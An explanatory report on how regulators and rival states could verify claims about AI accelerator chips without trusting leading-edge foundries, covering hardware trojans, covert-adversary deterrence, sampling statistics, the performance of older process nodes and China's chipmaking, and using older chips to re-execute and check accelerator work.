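# Checking the safety properties of AI chips without the most advanced chip factories

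## What has to be checked, and why the factory matters

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU or a TPU, built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. Developers train and run large models on thousands of these chips at a time. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues identify two choke points in the supply of these chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography equipment needed to make cutting-edge chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates their manufacture.

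Chipmakers group their manufacturing methods into generations called process nodes, each named by a nominal length such as 28 nm or 3 nm. Smaller lengths mean newer nodes. A leading-edge fab is a factory (or foundry) that makes chips on the newest nodes. Mature nodes, here 28 nm and larger, are older methods that many countries and firms can use or buy.

Many people have to rely on claims about AI chips without controlling one of the most advanced chip factories. They include customers who rent the chips, regulators who supervise the chips' owners, and governments that have signed agreements with rivals that own many of them. In this field, the prover is the chip or party whose claim or computation is being checked, and the verifier is the chip or party that checks it.

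### From written design to data centre

Engineers describe a chip's behaviour as text in a hardware description language. Design software turns this description into a network of logic gates, and then into a layout, a file of geometric shapes that fixes the position of every transistor and wire. Most firms license ready-made blocks of the design from other vendors and buy the design software. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists a rogue member of the in-house team, an untrustworthy supplier of blocks, and the design software as possible sources of a hardware trojan, which is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuit. Anyone who has the hardware description can read it and look for such a change, but the buyer of a finished commercial accelerator normally cannot, because the designer keeps the description as a trade secret.

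Most design firms no longer own a state-of-the-art factory, so they then send the layout file to an outside foundry, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains. The foundry turns the file into masks, the stencils that carry the pattern of each layer, and uses them to print many copies of the chip on a wafer of silicon. Someone who intercepts the file on the way could alter it, as could an intruder in the foundry's file store or a single employee with access. A foundry acting as a whole could change almost anything, from the overall layout down to single transistors, and no later software update can reliably repair the result. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited freedom at this stage, and they limit their study to one narrower kind of change.

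Researchers in this area commonly assume that every step except fabrication can be trusted. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) makes this assumption, and notes that the US government had ranked the untrusted foundry as the most significant weakness in the microelectronics supply chain. The assumption leaves the design stage unexamined, and a buyer who did not write the design has no reason to accept it.

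Once the wafer is made, design firms often hand testing and packaging to other outside companies, according to *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (2024). The same paper warns that a foundry can make more chips than its customer ordered, without altering the circuit, and that the extra chips appear in no one's records. The buyer receives a sealed package. Test programs will expose ordinary defects, but a trojan can stay inactive until a rare condition triggers it, and tests seldom create that condition. Cutting the package open and imaging the circuit shows far more, but destroys the chip.

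The chip ends up in a data centre, where its owner can change its wiring, its housing and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), hardware specialists generally think that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's built-in protections. Shavit adds that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that a later inspection would find. Without access to the site, an outsider can see very little. Harack and colleagues note that satellite images show a site's rough scale, but the same hardware can run very different computations.

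### Five claims about a chip

People who ask whether a chip is "safe" or "trustworthy" may have any of five properties in mind.

1. The chip matches its published design. Suppose a security chip guards the signing keys of a data centre and its design is open for anyone to read. A user wants to know that the silicon contains that circuit and nothing else.
2. A result came from the declared computation. A developer reports that a model passed a safety test, and a regulator wants to know that this model, and no tamer substitute, produced the answers. The most direct check is re-execution: running the claimed computation again and comparing the results.
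3. The record of workloads is complete. An operator declares ten training runs in a year, and the verifier wants to know whether there was an eleventh.
4. A limit on use holds. Shavit gives a commercial example: Nvidia used firmware to enforce limits on cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.
5. The chip is the one claimed, and is where its owner says it is. A firm states that a certain accelerator sits in its own data centre, and a government wants to know that the firm has not quietly resold it. An inspector can compare serial numbers on the spot. The remote counterpart is attestation, a statement signed with a key inside the chip about what the chip is or what it runs.

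Evidence for one of these can be worthless for another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on declared uses of computing power from checks that no undeclared uses exist. The second kind is harder, because a verifier can confirm a declared result by looking at one computation, but to confirm that nothing else ran it has to account for all the machine time in the building, and then for any buildings that nobody mentioned. Cryptography helps with only part of this. An operator can give the verifier a commitment, which is a cryptographic hash that fixes a record without revealing it. The verifier can later use the hash to check that nobody has rewritten the record, but not that the record was complete when the operator committed to it.

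Some of the properties also depend on others. Attestation is only as trustworthy as the circuit that signs the statement, so a verifier who accepts a chip's signed statement about its identity or firmware is assuming that the chip matches its design. Re-execution on a second machine does not require this assumption about the first machine. If the verifier's machine is trustworthy and the two results agree, the verifier can accept that result regardless of what the foundry did to the prover's chip.

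### Two meanings of independence

The trusted computing base of a system is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security claim to hold. A verifier needs the leading-edge fab to be honest only if the accelerator belongs to that set.

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about verifying leading-edge chips. Watching one being made would expose secrets that its designer, its foundry and their governments guard closely. Inspecting the finished chip doesn't work either, because no known technique can image all of its tens of billions of transistors, spread over dozens of layers, without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state that cuts open dozens of them still has no guarantee about the one it installs. Harack and colleagues conclude that a verification scheme must either arrange for cooperative production or keep leading-edge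 chips outside its trust boundary.

The first thing people may mean by independence from leading-edge fabs is that the checking doesn't need one. The accelerators still come from TSMC and stay untrusted, while the verifier uses slower equipment that it has better reason to trust. That equipment might use chips made with an older manufacturing process, or an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user configures after manufacture.

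Under the second, much more demanding meaning, the *AI computing itself* needs no leading-edge fab because trusted older chips run the models. Chips made on older nodes perform much worse, and whether this is a serious option depends on how much worse. Showing that an old chip can check a new one is not evidence that it could run the models in the new chip's place.

Either way, somebody has to make the trusted chips, and rivals may disagree about who. The simplest answer is a jointly trusted chip, which all the parties trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, rejects this for agreements between hostile states because he treats any information-processing chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the relying party's own country fabricated and assembled it. That leaves separately trusted chips, each trusted by only one party, whose outputs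 the parties compare. On this view, mature nodes matter because many countries have them, whether or not anyone can inspect the chips they produce.

### From the Trusted Foundry to agreements on AI

The US Department of Defense faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In 2003 Deputy Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to obtain trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications. In 2004 the department and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry Program, with IBM as the sole provider of secure foundry services (Blessing 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*).

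The programme vetted the people and processes behind the chips rather than looking for trojans in finished ones. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes assessments of the integrity of everyone who designed, made and distributed the chips, with security clearances for plants and staff. By August 2014 the department had accredited 64 suppliers, but only IBM offered leading-edge technology that met its needs. Two months later IBM announced that it would transfer its chip-making business to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. Blessing recounts that in 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up on nodes below 12 nm, and the programme could no longer guarantee access to state-of-the-art chips.

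The reasons for this are mostly economic. Leading-edge factories cost billions of dollars and need high-volume production to be viable, while the military orders many kinds of chip in small numbers. The US National Academies judged that neither the Defense Department nor its suppliers could maintain a state-of-the-art factory. The US government has responded by subsidising domestic plants and by starting to ask for evidence about the chips themselves. GAO (2025) counted $30.9 billion in direct awards to 19 companies by July 2025, with nearly 40 per cent of the funded projects intended for leading-edge logic chips. A 2025 Defense Department instruction, DoDI 5200.50, requires evidence-based assurance in decisions about microelectronics. Its main purpose is to give the department more ways to manage risk when no trusted supplier is available.

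A domestic plant may give the American government enough assurance about its chips, but it gives none to a foreign government that has to rely on chips made there. Proposals for verifying AI agreements address this second situation. In Shavit's 2023 proposal, a verifier checks whether a company or state has followed agreed rules on large training runs. Unlike the Pentagon, which wanted assurance about chips it would own and operate, this verifier wants assurance about chips that belong to the party it is checking.

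### The covert adversary

If that party will do anything to cheat, verification looks hopeless. Most proposals assume a milder opponent called a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects not to be caught.

The idea comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied protocols in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from private inputs. Earlier work had mostly assumed one of two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, and protection against it is efficient but weak. A malicious party may do anything, and protection against it took so much computation that hardly anyone could use it. Aumann and Lindell argued that companies, governments and diplomats usually fall in between, because they would cheat if they could avoid the embarrassment of being caught.

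Their definition uses a deterrence factor, ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy gives the cheat a probability *q* of success, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × *q*. The definition doesn't require protocols to prevent cheating, which lets them be much more efficient. In the general construction, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies and a three-way split of each input bit give ε = 1/2, while ten copies and a ten-way split give about 9/10. In a competing protocol that was secure against malicious parties, the parameter that had a comparable effect on the amount of communication had to be at least 680.

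Cankaya applies the same reasoning to treaties. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the loss must be more than twice the expected gain, but at 95 per cent it need only be slightly larger than the gain. A verifier therefore needs a good chance of catching one violation out of many, and does not have to examine everything or make violations impossible.

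The assumption can fail if a state has decided to leave an agreement and no longer minds being seen, or if a single undetected violation would bring a decisive advantage that no realistic penalty outweighs. Cankaya also worries that the prover can rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment and attempt only what has worked there. Layering different checks makes such rehearsal harder, because the prover must get past all of them on every attempt.

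### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of the items in some population are violations. The items might be chips, or entries in a log of computations. A verifier picks one at random and examines it. The chance that it is clean is 1 − *p*. If the verifier makes *n* such picks, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability *P* of finding at least one violation is

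P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the violation rate *p* is 1 per cent and a verifier makes 300 checks, the chance of finding no violations is 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so the chance *P* of finding at least one is about 95 per cent. With 100 checks, *P* is only 63 per cent. The number of checks needed for a given *P* is n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p), which gives 298.07 for 95 per cent. Process Excellence Network, a trade site on quality control, works through the same example and rounds up to 299. If the violation rate is 0.1 per cent, the verifier needs 2,995 checks, about ten times as many. For an even chance of finding a violation at the 1 per cent rate, 69 checks are enough.

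The formula does not include the size of the population. It assumes that an inspector may pick the same item twice. An inspector who never repeats an item has a slightly higher probability of detection. With 300 checks and a 1 per cent rate, that probability is 97.2 per cent in a population of 1,000, 95.3 per cent in 10,000 and 95.1 per cent in a million.

The rule assumes a fixed rate of violations, but a violation of fixed size is a smaller share of a larger stock, so larger stockpiles need larger samples. Shavit calculated how many chips an inspector must sample in a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run as large as that of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. The number was 29 for an owner of 1,000 accelerators, about 3,000 for 100,000 and about 300,000 for ten million. The verifier must therefore first decide the smallest violation worth catching. Nuclear inspectors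 do the same. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sizes its samples by the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to amount to a significant quantity of nuclear material. Sampling is unsuitable where one altered chip could expose a whole group of accelerators. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to guard against that danger by inspecting finished chips, and 300 random picks from a million would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding the single bad one.

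The formula assumes that the choice is random and that it covers the whole population. The prover must not be able to predict or steer the choice, so the verifier collects commitments to the records before announcing which entries it wants to see. A chip that the foundry made off the books cannot be selected, however many checks the verifier performs, so Shavit's scheme includes tracking every chip from the factory onwards.

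The other assumption is that a check always detects a violation when it examines one. If checks detect only half of the violations they examine, the effective rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The probability that 300 checks detect at least one violation is then 78 per cent, and the verifier needs 598 checks to bring it back to 95 per cent. If the inspection method cannot detect a trojan at all, the effective rate is zero and more checks do not help.

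Checks can also raise false alarms, because hardware faults and software bugs produce mismatches that look like cheating. Cankaya warns that a covert adversary may hide behind these mismatches, while a verifier who treats each one as a breach will soon wreck the agreement. By the same formula, if 1 per cent of checks on honest work raise a false alarm, an innocent operator has a 95 per cent chance of facing at least one in 300 checks. Reducing that chance to about 3 per cent requires a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

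## How much AI computing is possible on older processes

A newer process node fits more transistors into each square millimetre, uses less energy per operation and lets transistors switch faster. The size of these gains determines whether trusted older chips can run AI models themselves or can only check the accelerators that run them.

### What a newer node buys

For several decades chipmakers could rely on a scaling rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. If every length on a chip and the supply voltage shrink to a fraction *s* of their old values, each transistor covers *s*² of its old area. The energy needed to switch it is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls to *s* of its old value and the squared voltage to *s*², so the energy falls to *s*³. Halving the lengths and the voltage would give four times as many transistors in the same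 area, each switching twice as fast and using an eighth of the energy per switch.

The rule broke down in the mid-2000s because voltage stopped falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leak grows steeply as the switching voltage comes down. With the voltage nearly fixed, energy falls only about as fast as capacitance. Node names also no longer match physical lengths, and nothing on a 3 nm chip measures 3 nm. On-chip memory cells have shrunk least in recent years, and TSMC's 3 nm cells are hardly smaller than its 5 nm ones. This hurts accelerators in particular because they keep so much working data on the chip. In Google's first TPU, data buffers took up 37 per cent of the silicon and arithmetic units 30 per cent, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017).

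*Defying Moore*, a study of whether specialised 12 nm chips can compete with newer ones, gives these estimates relative to 12 nm:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The process names imply a fourfold shrink from 12 nm to 3 nm, for which the classical scaling rule predicts 16 times the density and 1/64 of the energy per operation. The table shows only 7 times the density, and if its power figures refer to a fixed clock rate, energy per operation falls by a factor of only 2.3. The cost per transistor has barely fallen since 7 nm.

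Faster logic only helps while the chip is waiting for arithmetic. Much of the time it waits for data from external memory, and the speed of that memory doesn't depend on the logic node. *Defying Moore* estimates the gain from a new node with Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Each *r* is the share of running time spent on one kind of work (bandwidth-limited, compute-limited or latency-limited), and each *s* is the factor by which that work gets faster. In the study, moving from 12 nm to 3 nm gives an s_c of 14.5, the product of the gains in density and clock speed, and an s_bw of 1. If 64 per cent of the running time is compute-limited and 26 per cent is bandwidth-limited, the whole workload runs 2.9 times as fast. Infinitely fast logic would make it only 3.8 times as fast, because the bandwidth-limited work would still take as long as before.

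The study takes its 64 per cent from a hypothetical 3 nm chip, although the formula requires shares measured on the older chip. This makes little difference. On Nvidia's V100, a real 12 nm chip, training the language model BERT spent 72 per cent of its time on arithmetic and 25 per cent on memory bandwidth, which gives a speed-up of about 3.2. The mix of work matters far more, since a job that spends 95 per cent of its time on arithmetic and the rest on memory would speed up by a factor of 8.7. The calculation also assumes that the 12 nm chip has the same external memory and die size (about 800 mm²) as the 3 nm chip.

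A better design can make up for an older node, at least for a while. Google's 28 nm TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the GPU and the CPU that Google was using at the time, with 30 to 80 times the operations per watt, even though the GPU was also a 28 nm chip. *Defying Moore* argues that there is still room for such gains. In its simulations, a 12 nm design called Galileo ran standard AI benchmarks more than twice as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100. Compared with the 5 nm H100, it was only 1.4 times as fast for inference (running a trained model) and 1.1 times as fast for training, and it was slower at training BERT. Galileo exists only as a simulation. Its advantage comes mostly from keeping its arithmetic units busier, which the designers of newer chips can also do. Nvidia's current Rubin GPU has 15 times the peak 8-bit throughput of the larger version of Galileo.

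### Four accelerators and one rack

Real chips give a firmer basis for comparison. The figures for the TPU come from Jouppi and colleagues, and those for the 14 nm GroqChip come from Groq's product brief (2024). Xu (2025) announced the specifications of Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. Nvidia publishes the specifications of Rubin.

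| Accelerator | Node | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Power | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (first) | 28 nm | 92 | 75 W | 8 GiB | 0.034 TB/s |
| GroqChip | 14 nm | 750 | 215 W | 0.23 GB, on the chip | 80 TB/s, on the chip |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | SMIC, 7 nm class | 1,000 | hundreds of watts | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC, 3 nm class | 17,500 | about 2,500 W, with site overhead | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

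The power figure for Rubin is an average. Nvidia puts 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each, including their share of processors, networking and cooling. The other figures cover the chip alone, which makes the older chips look more efficient by comparison. The number formats also differ. The TPU and the GroqChip multiply 8-bit integers, while the two newer chips use FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Rubin has little hardware for integers. An earlier Nvidia table, which Wccftech reproduced, lists only 250 trillion integer operations per second, so one GroqChip would match three Rubins on integer operations.

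Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 GPUs. Each rack performs 1,260,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, holds 20.7 TB of fast memory and reads it at 1,400 TB/s. By the average above, it accounts for about 180 kW. The number of older chips needed depends on which of these properties they have to match.

| Accelerator | Chips to match throughput | Power of those chips | Chips to match memory bandwidth | Chips to match memory capacity |
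|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU (first) | 13,700 | 1.0 MW | 41,000 | 2,400 |
| GroqChip | 1,680 | 0.36 MW | 18 | 90,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,260 | 0.76 MW, if each draws 600 W | 350 | 144 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 72 | 0.18 MW, with site overhead | 72 | 72 |

The 600 W is an assumption, and every 100 W more or less changes the Ascend total by 126 kW.

On peak arithmetic alone, the older chips do better than their age would suggest. The GroqChip uses only twice as much energy per operation as Rubin. The gap in density is larger. Groq's slides (2022) give about one trillion operations per second per square millimetre for the GroqChip. Rubin must reach at least ten trillion per square millimetre, because it has two compute dies and a single die can't be much larger than 850 mm². A tenfold gap in density and a twofold gap in energy are roughly what one would expect from the scaling table.

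The TPU's peak arithmetic rate overstates its performance in practice, though. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip has to perform about 1,350 multiplications for every byte of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that it reads. One of the language workloads that Jouppi and colleagues tested allowed only 64, which limits the chip to about 5 per cent of its peak. Memory bandwidth limited four of their six workloads. They estimated that giving the TPU the same memory as the GPU they compared it with would triple its achieved throughput.

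Replacing AI computing with 28 nm chips is therefore possible in principle, but it would take an enormous number of them. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship computing power equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026. Matching one per cent of that would take about five million TPUs running at their peak rate, and 370 MW of power, not counting servers and cooling. A modern 28 nm design would do better than one from 2015, but it would have to be several times as efficient just to match Rubin on arithmetic, and the bandwidth problem would remain.

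### What China can make without TSMC

China is making the largest effort to build AI chips without the newest factories. Export controls prevent its leading foundry, SMIC, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it makes 7 nm-class chips with an older generation. These older machines have to pattern some layers several times, which lowers output and raises costs. SMIC's process is still far more advanced than the mature nodes that many countries have. It shows the most that a large country has managed under such restrictions, but it is weak evidence of what a typical verifier could make.

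SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process used for Rubin fits 224 million. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 showed that density had continued to improve but efficiency lagged significantly. Huawei's Xu also said that mainland China would trail in process nodes for a relatively long time.

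There is little public evidence on yield, the share of chips that work. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cites a Financial Times report of nearly 40 per cent for the 910C, Huawei's previous accelerator, with a target of 60 per cent. Tom's Hardware reported that four in five chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC, missed their targets. Neither figure is for the Ascend 950, and the 910C figure needs particular caution because many of that chip's dies reportedly came from TSMC.

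Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the yield (the share of dies that work) is exp(−*D* × *A*), where *D* is the density of defects and *A* is the area of the die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would. This probably explains why Huawei switched from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield per die from 18 to 35 per cent.

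Sources disagree about what limits China's output of AI chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) attributes the limit to a shortage of 7 nm-class manufacturing, while Epoch AI attributes it to memory. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year. If each chip used two 400 mm² dies, a wafer would hold about 140 dies. Even at a yield of 20 per cent, Huawei would need fewer than 9,000 wafers a month. On these figures, Huawei has enough silicon for its accelerators, but phone chips and other designers' chips compete for the same wafers, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

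SMIC's results cover all of its nodes, so they do not settle how much AI computing is possible on older processes. The company used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and could not fully meet demand, as Tom's Hardware reported in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion the next quarter, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. But its co-chief executive credited much of the growth to power-management, memory and controller chips that surround AI processors.

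Few Ascend chips are available outside China. *Huawei не способна удовлетворить спрос даже внутри Китая* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Huawei has dropped plans for a full international launch because it cannot meet demand at home. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Huawei's 2026 output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

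### Memory, packaging and interconnect

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the logic die. It is made in separate factories from the logic die, and Nvidia's suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A designer who moves from 3 nm to 12 nm logic can still attach HBM, since working interfaces exist even at 16 nm, but still needs a supplier. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese producers can provide to Huawei. Chinese firms had stockpiled around 13 million foreign stacks before export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year.

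Huawei has responded by splitting its new chip into two versions. The 950DT gets the scarce fast memory, which has a bandwidth of 4 TB/s. The 950PR has 128 GB of slower memory, at 1.6 TB/s, and Huawei intends it for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input. During prefill the chip processes many tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it fetches. In the next stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights again for each token, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

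Groq's chip uses no HBM and keeps everything in memory on the logic die, which gives it very high bandwidth but very little capacity. ALCF's *System Overview* describes a GroqRack as holding 72 chips, the same number as Nvidia's rack, but their memory adds up to less than 17 GB, about a thousandth of what the Nvidia rack has. Just holding a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 4,300 GroqChips, which would draw over 900 kW.

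Chipmakers also depend on the packaging industry. In a conventional accelerator, the logic and the HBM sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires. Tom's Hardware notes that US rules bar Huawei from TSMC's packaging lines as well as its advanced nodes. Chinese firms have decades of experience in packaging, so it is a smaller obstacle for China than lithography, but older logic makes packaging harder. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, due in 2028, while improvements in the node will probably increase density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies per package, and a larger package contains more parts that can fail.

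Weaker chips have to work together in larger numbers, which makes the connections between them more important. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 Ascend chips across 160 cabinets, and about 25 of those cabinets match the FP8 throughput of one Nvidia rack. Inside Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks, every chip can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot provide this for thousands of chips, so neighbouring chips have fast links while distant ones share slower routes. The share of the SuperPoD's peak performance that a user gets therefore depends on whether the software can keep heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area but notes that the company has not published the measurements needed to show how well they perform.

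### Stacked chips and hard-wired models

Some designers hope to get around the limits of an older node by building upwards. Huawei's LogicFolding stacks one layer of logic on another. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 using 5 nm-class layers, and it reports that folding its 2026 phone chip raised density by 54 per cent and cut power by 41 per cent. These claims are partly plausible, because a short vertical connection can replace a long wire across the chip.

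A phone chip is easier to stack than an AI chip because it produces less heat, and stacking puts the heat of two layers into the area of one. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, while an Ascend draws hundreds. Stacking also lowers yield. If 70 per cent of small dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will. With 800 mm² dies and the same density of defects, only 1 to 2 per cent of stacks would work, before counting any bonding failures. Stacking doesn't improve the older transistors themselves, and Epoch AI expects the result to be worse than a flat 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost. The first Ascend with LogicFolding is due in 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack 1.6 nm-class logic in 2028.

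The case for stacking *memory* on logic is stronger, at least for work limited by bandwidth. A flat chip exchanges data with its memory through its edges. Doubling the length of its sides quadruples the area available for arithmetic but only doubles the room for memory connections. Memory bonded to the face of the chip can connect across the whole surface, so bandwidth grows along with arithmetic. The TPU shows how much an old chip can gain from better memory. For decode, an older chip with stacked memory might well outperform a newer one without it. It would still be slower in prefill and most training, and the designer would still need a source of memory dies and a factory that can bond them. Makers of newer chips also plan to stack memory.

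A more radical idea is to build the weights of one trained model into the circuit, so that the chip never has to fetch them. This removes most of the memory traffic in decode, but the weights take up a lot of chip area. Scaling TSMC's 3 nm density by the area figures in *Defying Moore* gives about 31 million transistors per square millimetre at 12 nm, or 25 billion on an 800 mm² die. A trillion four-bit weights, at one transistor per bit, would fill 160 such dies and leave no room for arithmetic. They would fill 22 dies on the 3 nm process, so building in the weights does not narrow the density gap. The approach looks realistic for models with about eight billion weights, which would need only slightly more than one 12 nm die.

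The larger problem is that a developer may have replaced the model by the time the chip is ready, since *Defying Moore* puts a typical chip project at about 18 months. Restricting the weights to a few wiring layers would shorten the delay, because only the masks for those layers would have to change. The chip would still need ordinary memory for each user's conversation, and it could not be used for training.

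### Older chips as checkers

Older chips can check the accelerators' work even if they are slower, because they need to re-execute only a fraction of it. Suppose the accelerators at a site draw power *W* and perform *e* operations per joule, and the verifier adds older chips that draw *b* × *W* and perform *e*/*k* operations per joule. The accelerators perform *We* operations per second and the older chips perform *bWe*/*k*, so the older chips can re-execute a fraction *b*/*k* of the work.

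With *b* = 1 per cent and *k* = 20, the checker can repeat 0.05 per cent of the accelerators' work, or one part in 2,000. To repeat all of it, *b* would have to equal *k*, so the checker would use 20 times as much power as the accelerators. Twenty is a reasonable round number for 28 nm chips. A server with four of Google's TPUs is rated at 861 W and is about 16 times less efficient than Rubin at peak. For the GroqChip alone, *k* is about 2, and the share rises to 0.5 per cent.

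Whether checking 0.05 per cent of the work is enough depends on how many pieces of work the cheating involves. Suppose the verifier divides the work into items that take equal amounts of computing and picks among them at random. If *V* of the items are violations, the sampling rule gives a probability of 1 − (1 − *b*/*k*)^*V* of picking at least one. For that probability to reach 95 per cent, *V* must be about 3*k*/*b*, or 6,000 items, whatever the size of the site. If a service gave 100 million answers a day, the checker would have time for 50,000 of them, and the verifier would probably notice if an undeclared model had produced 6,000 of the 100 million, or 0.006 per cent.

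Training can be checked the same way if the developer saves enough intermediate states for the verifier to start from any point. If a developer misreports 1 per cent of one Nvidia rack's time over a year, the verifier needs 299 checks. The verifier's share of computing is enough for these if it divides the year into about 600,000 segments of 53 seconds. The checker for one rack would draw 1.8 kW and take 29 hours to repeat a single segment, so the 299 checks would take the whole year. After a month, it would have finished about 25 checks, with a 22 per cent chance of having caught any misreporting. At a site with 1,000 racks and as many checkers, the verifier would have 1,000 results after 29 hours.

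Random checks at this rate would catch a single forged result, such as one falsified safety test, only one time in 2,000. If the verifier knows which result matters, it can re-execute that one. However high the rate, re-execution covers only the work that the operator has declared.

A checker that repeats only one answer in 2,000 still needs every weight of the model that produced it. The checker's 1.8 kW could power at most 24 TPUs, which together have about 200 GB of memory, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 GB. So the checker would have to read the model from storage one layer at a time, and pass many sampled answers through each layer before loading the next.

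This works because the checker already has the answers, so it can process all the tokens of an answer together, as in prefill, instead of generating them one at a time. If its storage delivers 10 GB/s, as ordinary flash drives can, loading the 1 TB model takes 100 seconds. At peak, 24 TPUs could process about 110,000 tokens in that time, if each token uses every weight once. A batch of that size keeps the arithmetic units busy without any HBM. Training needs more storage, commonly around 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and running averages, so a trillion-weight model would need about 16 TB.

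The memory and storage chips will often come from factories that the verifier doesn't trust. The verifier doesn't need to trust these chips if the trusted logic chip attaches a cryptographic code to every block it writes out and checks the code when it reads the block back. The logic chip needs a little memory of its own for the key and for a hash that shows whether a block is the latest version. A faulty or malicious memory chip could then stop a check from finishing but could not change the result unnoticed.

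## Designing chips so that alterations are hard to hide

A trojan inside the checker's own logic chip would defeat this arrangement. Designers can reduce this risk before manufacture by keeping the design small enough to prove correct and arranging the circuit so that a foundry has trouble altering it usefully. If a processor is too complicated for that, they can put a small trusted chip between it and the outside world.

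### Proving a design correct

Testing alone cannot show that a circuit is correct. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) cites a demonstration that a multiplier that gives the wrong product for even one pair could expose the RSA encryption keys on every device that contains it.

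Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that covers every input. One widely used form is equivalence checking, which checks whether two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. The software feeds the same inputs to both and connects each pair of outputs to an extra gate that produces a 1 when they differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates produce a 1. Such an input gives engineers an example of how the circuits differ, while a proof that none exists shows that they are equivalent. For example, "a AND (b OR c)" matches "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" on all eight combinations of inputs, although the second version uses an extra gate.

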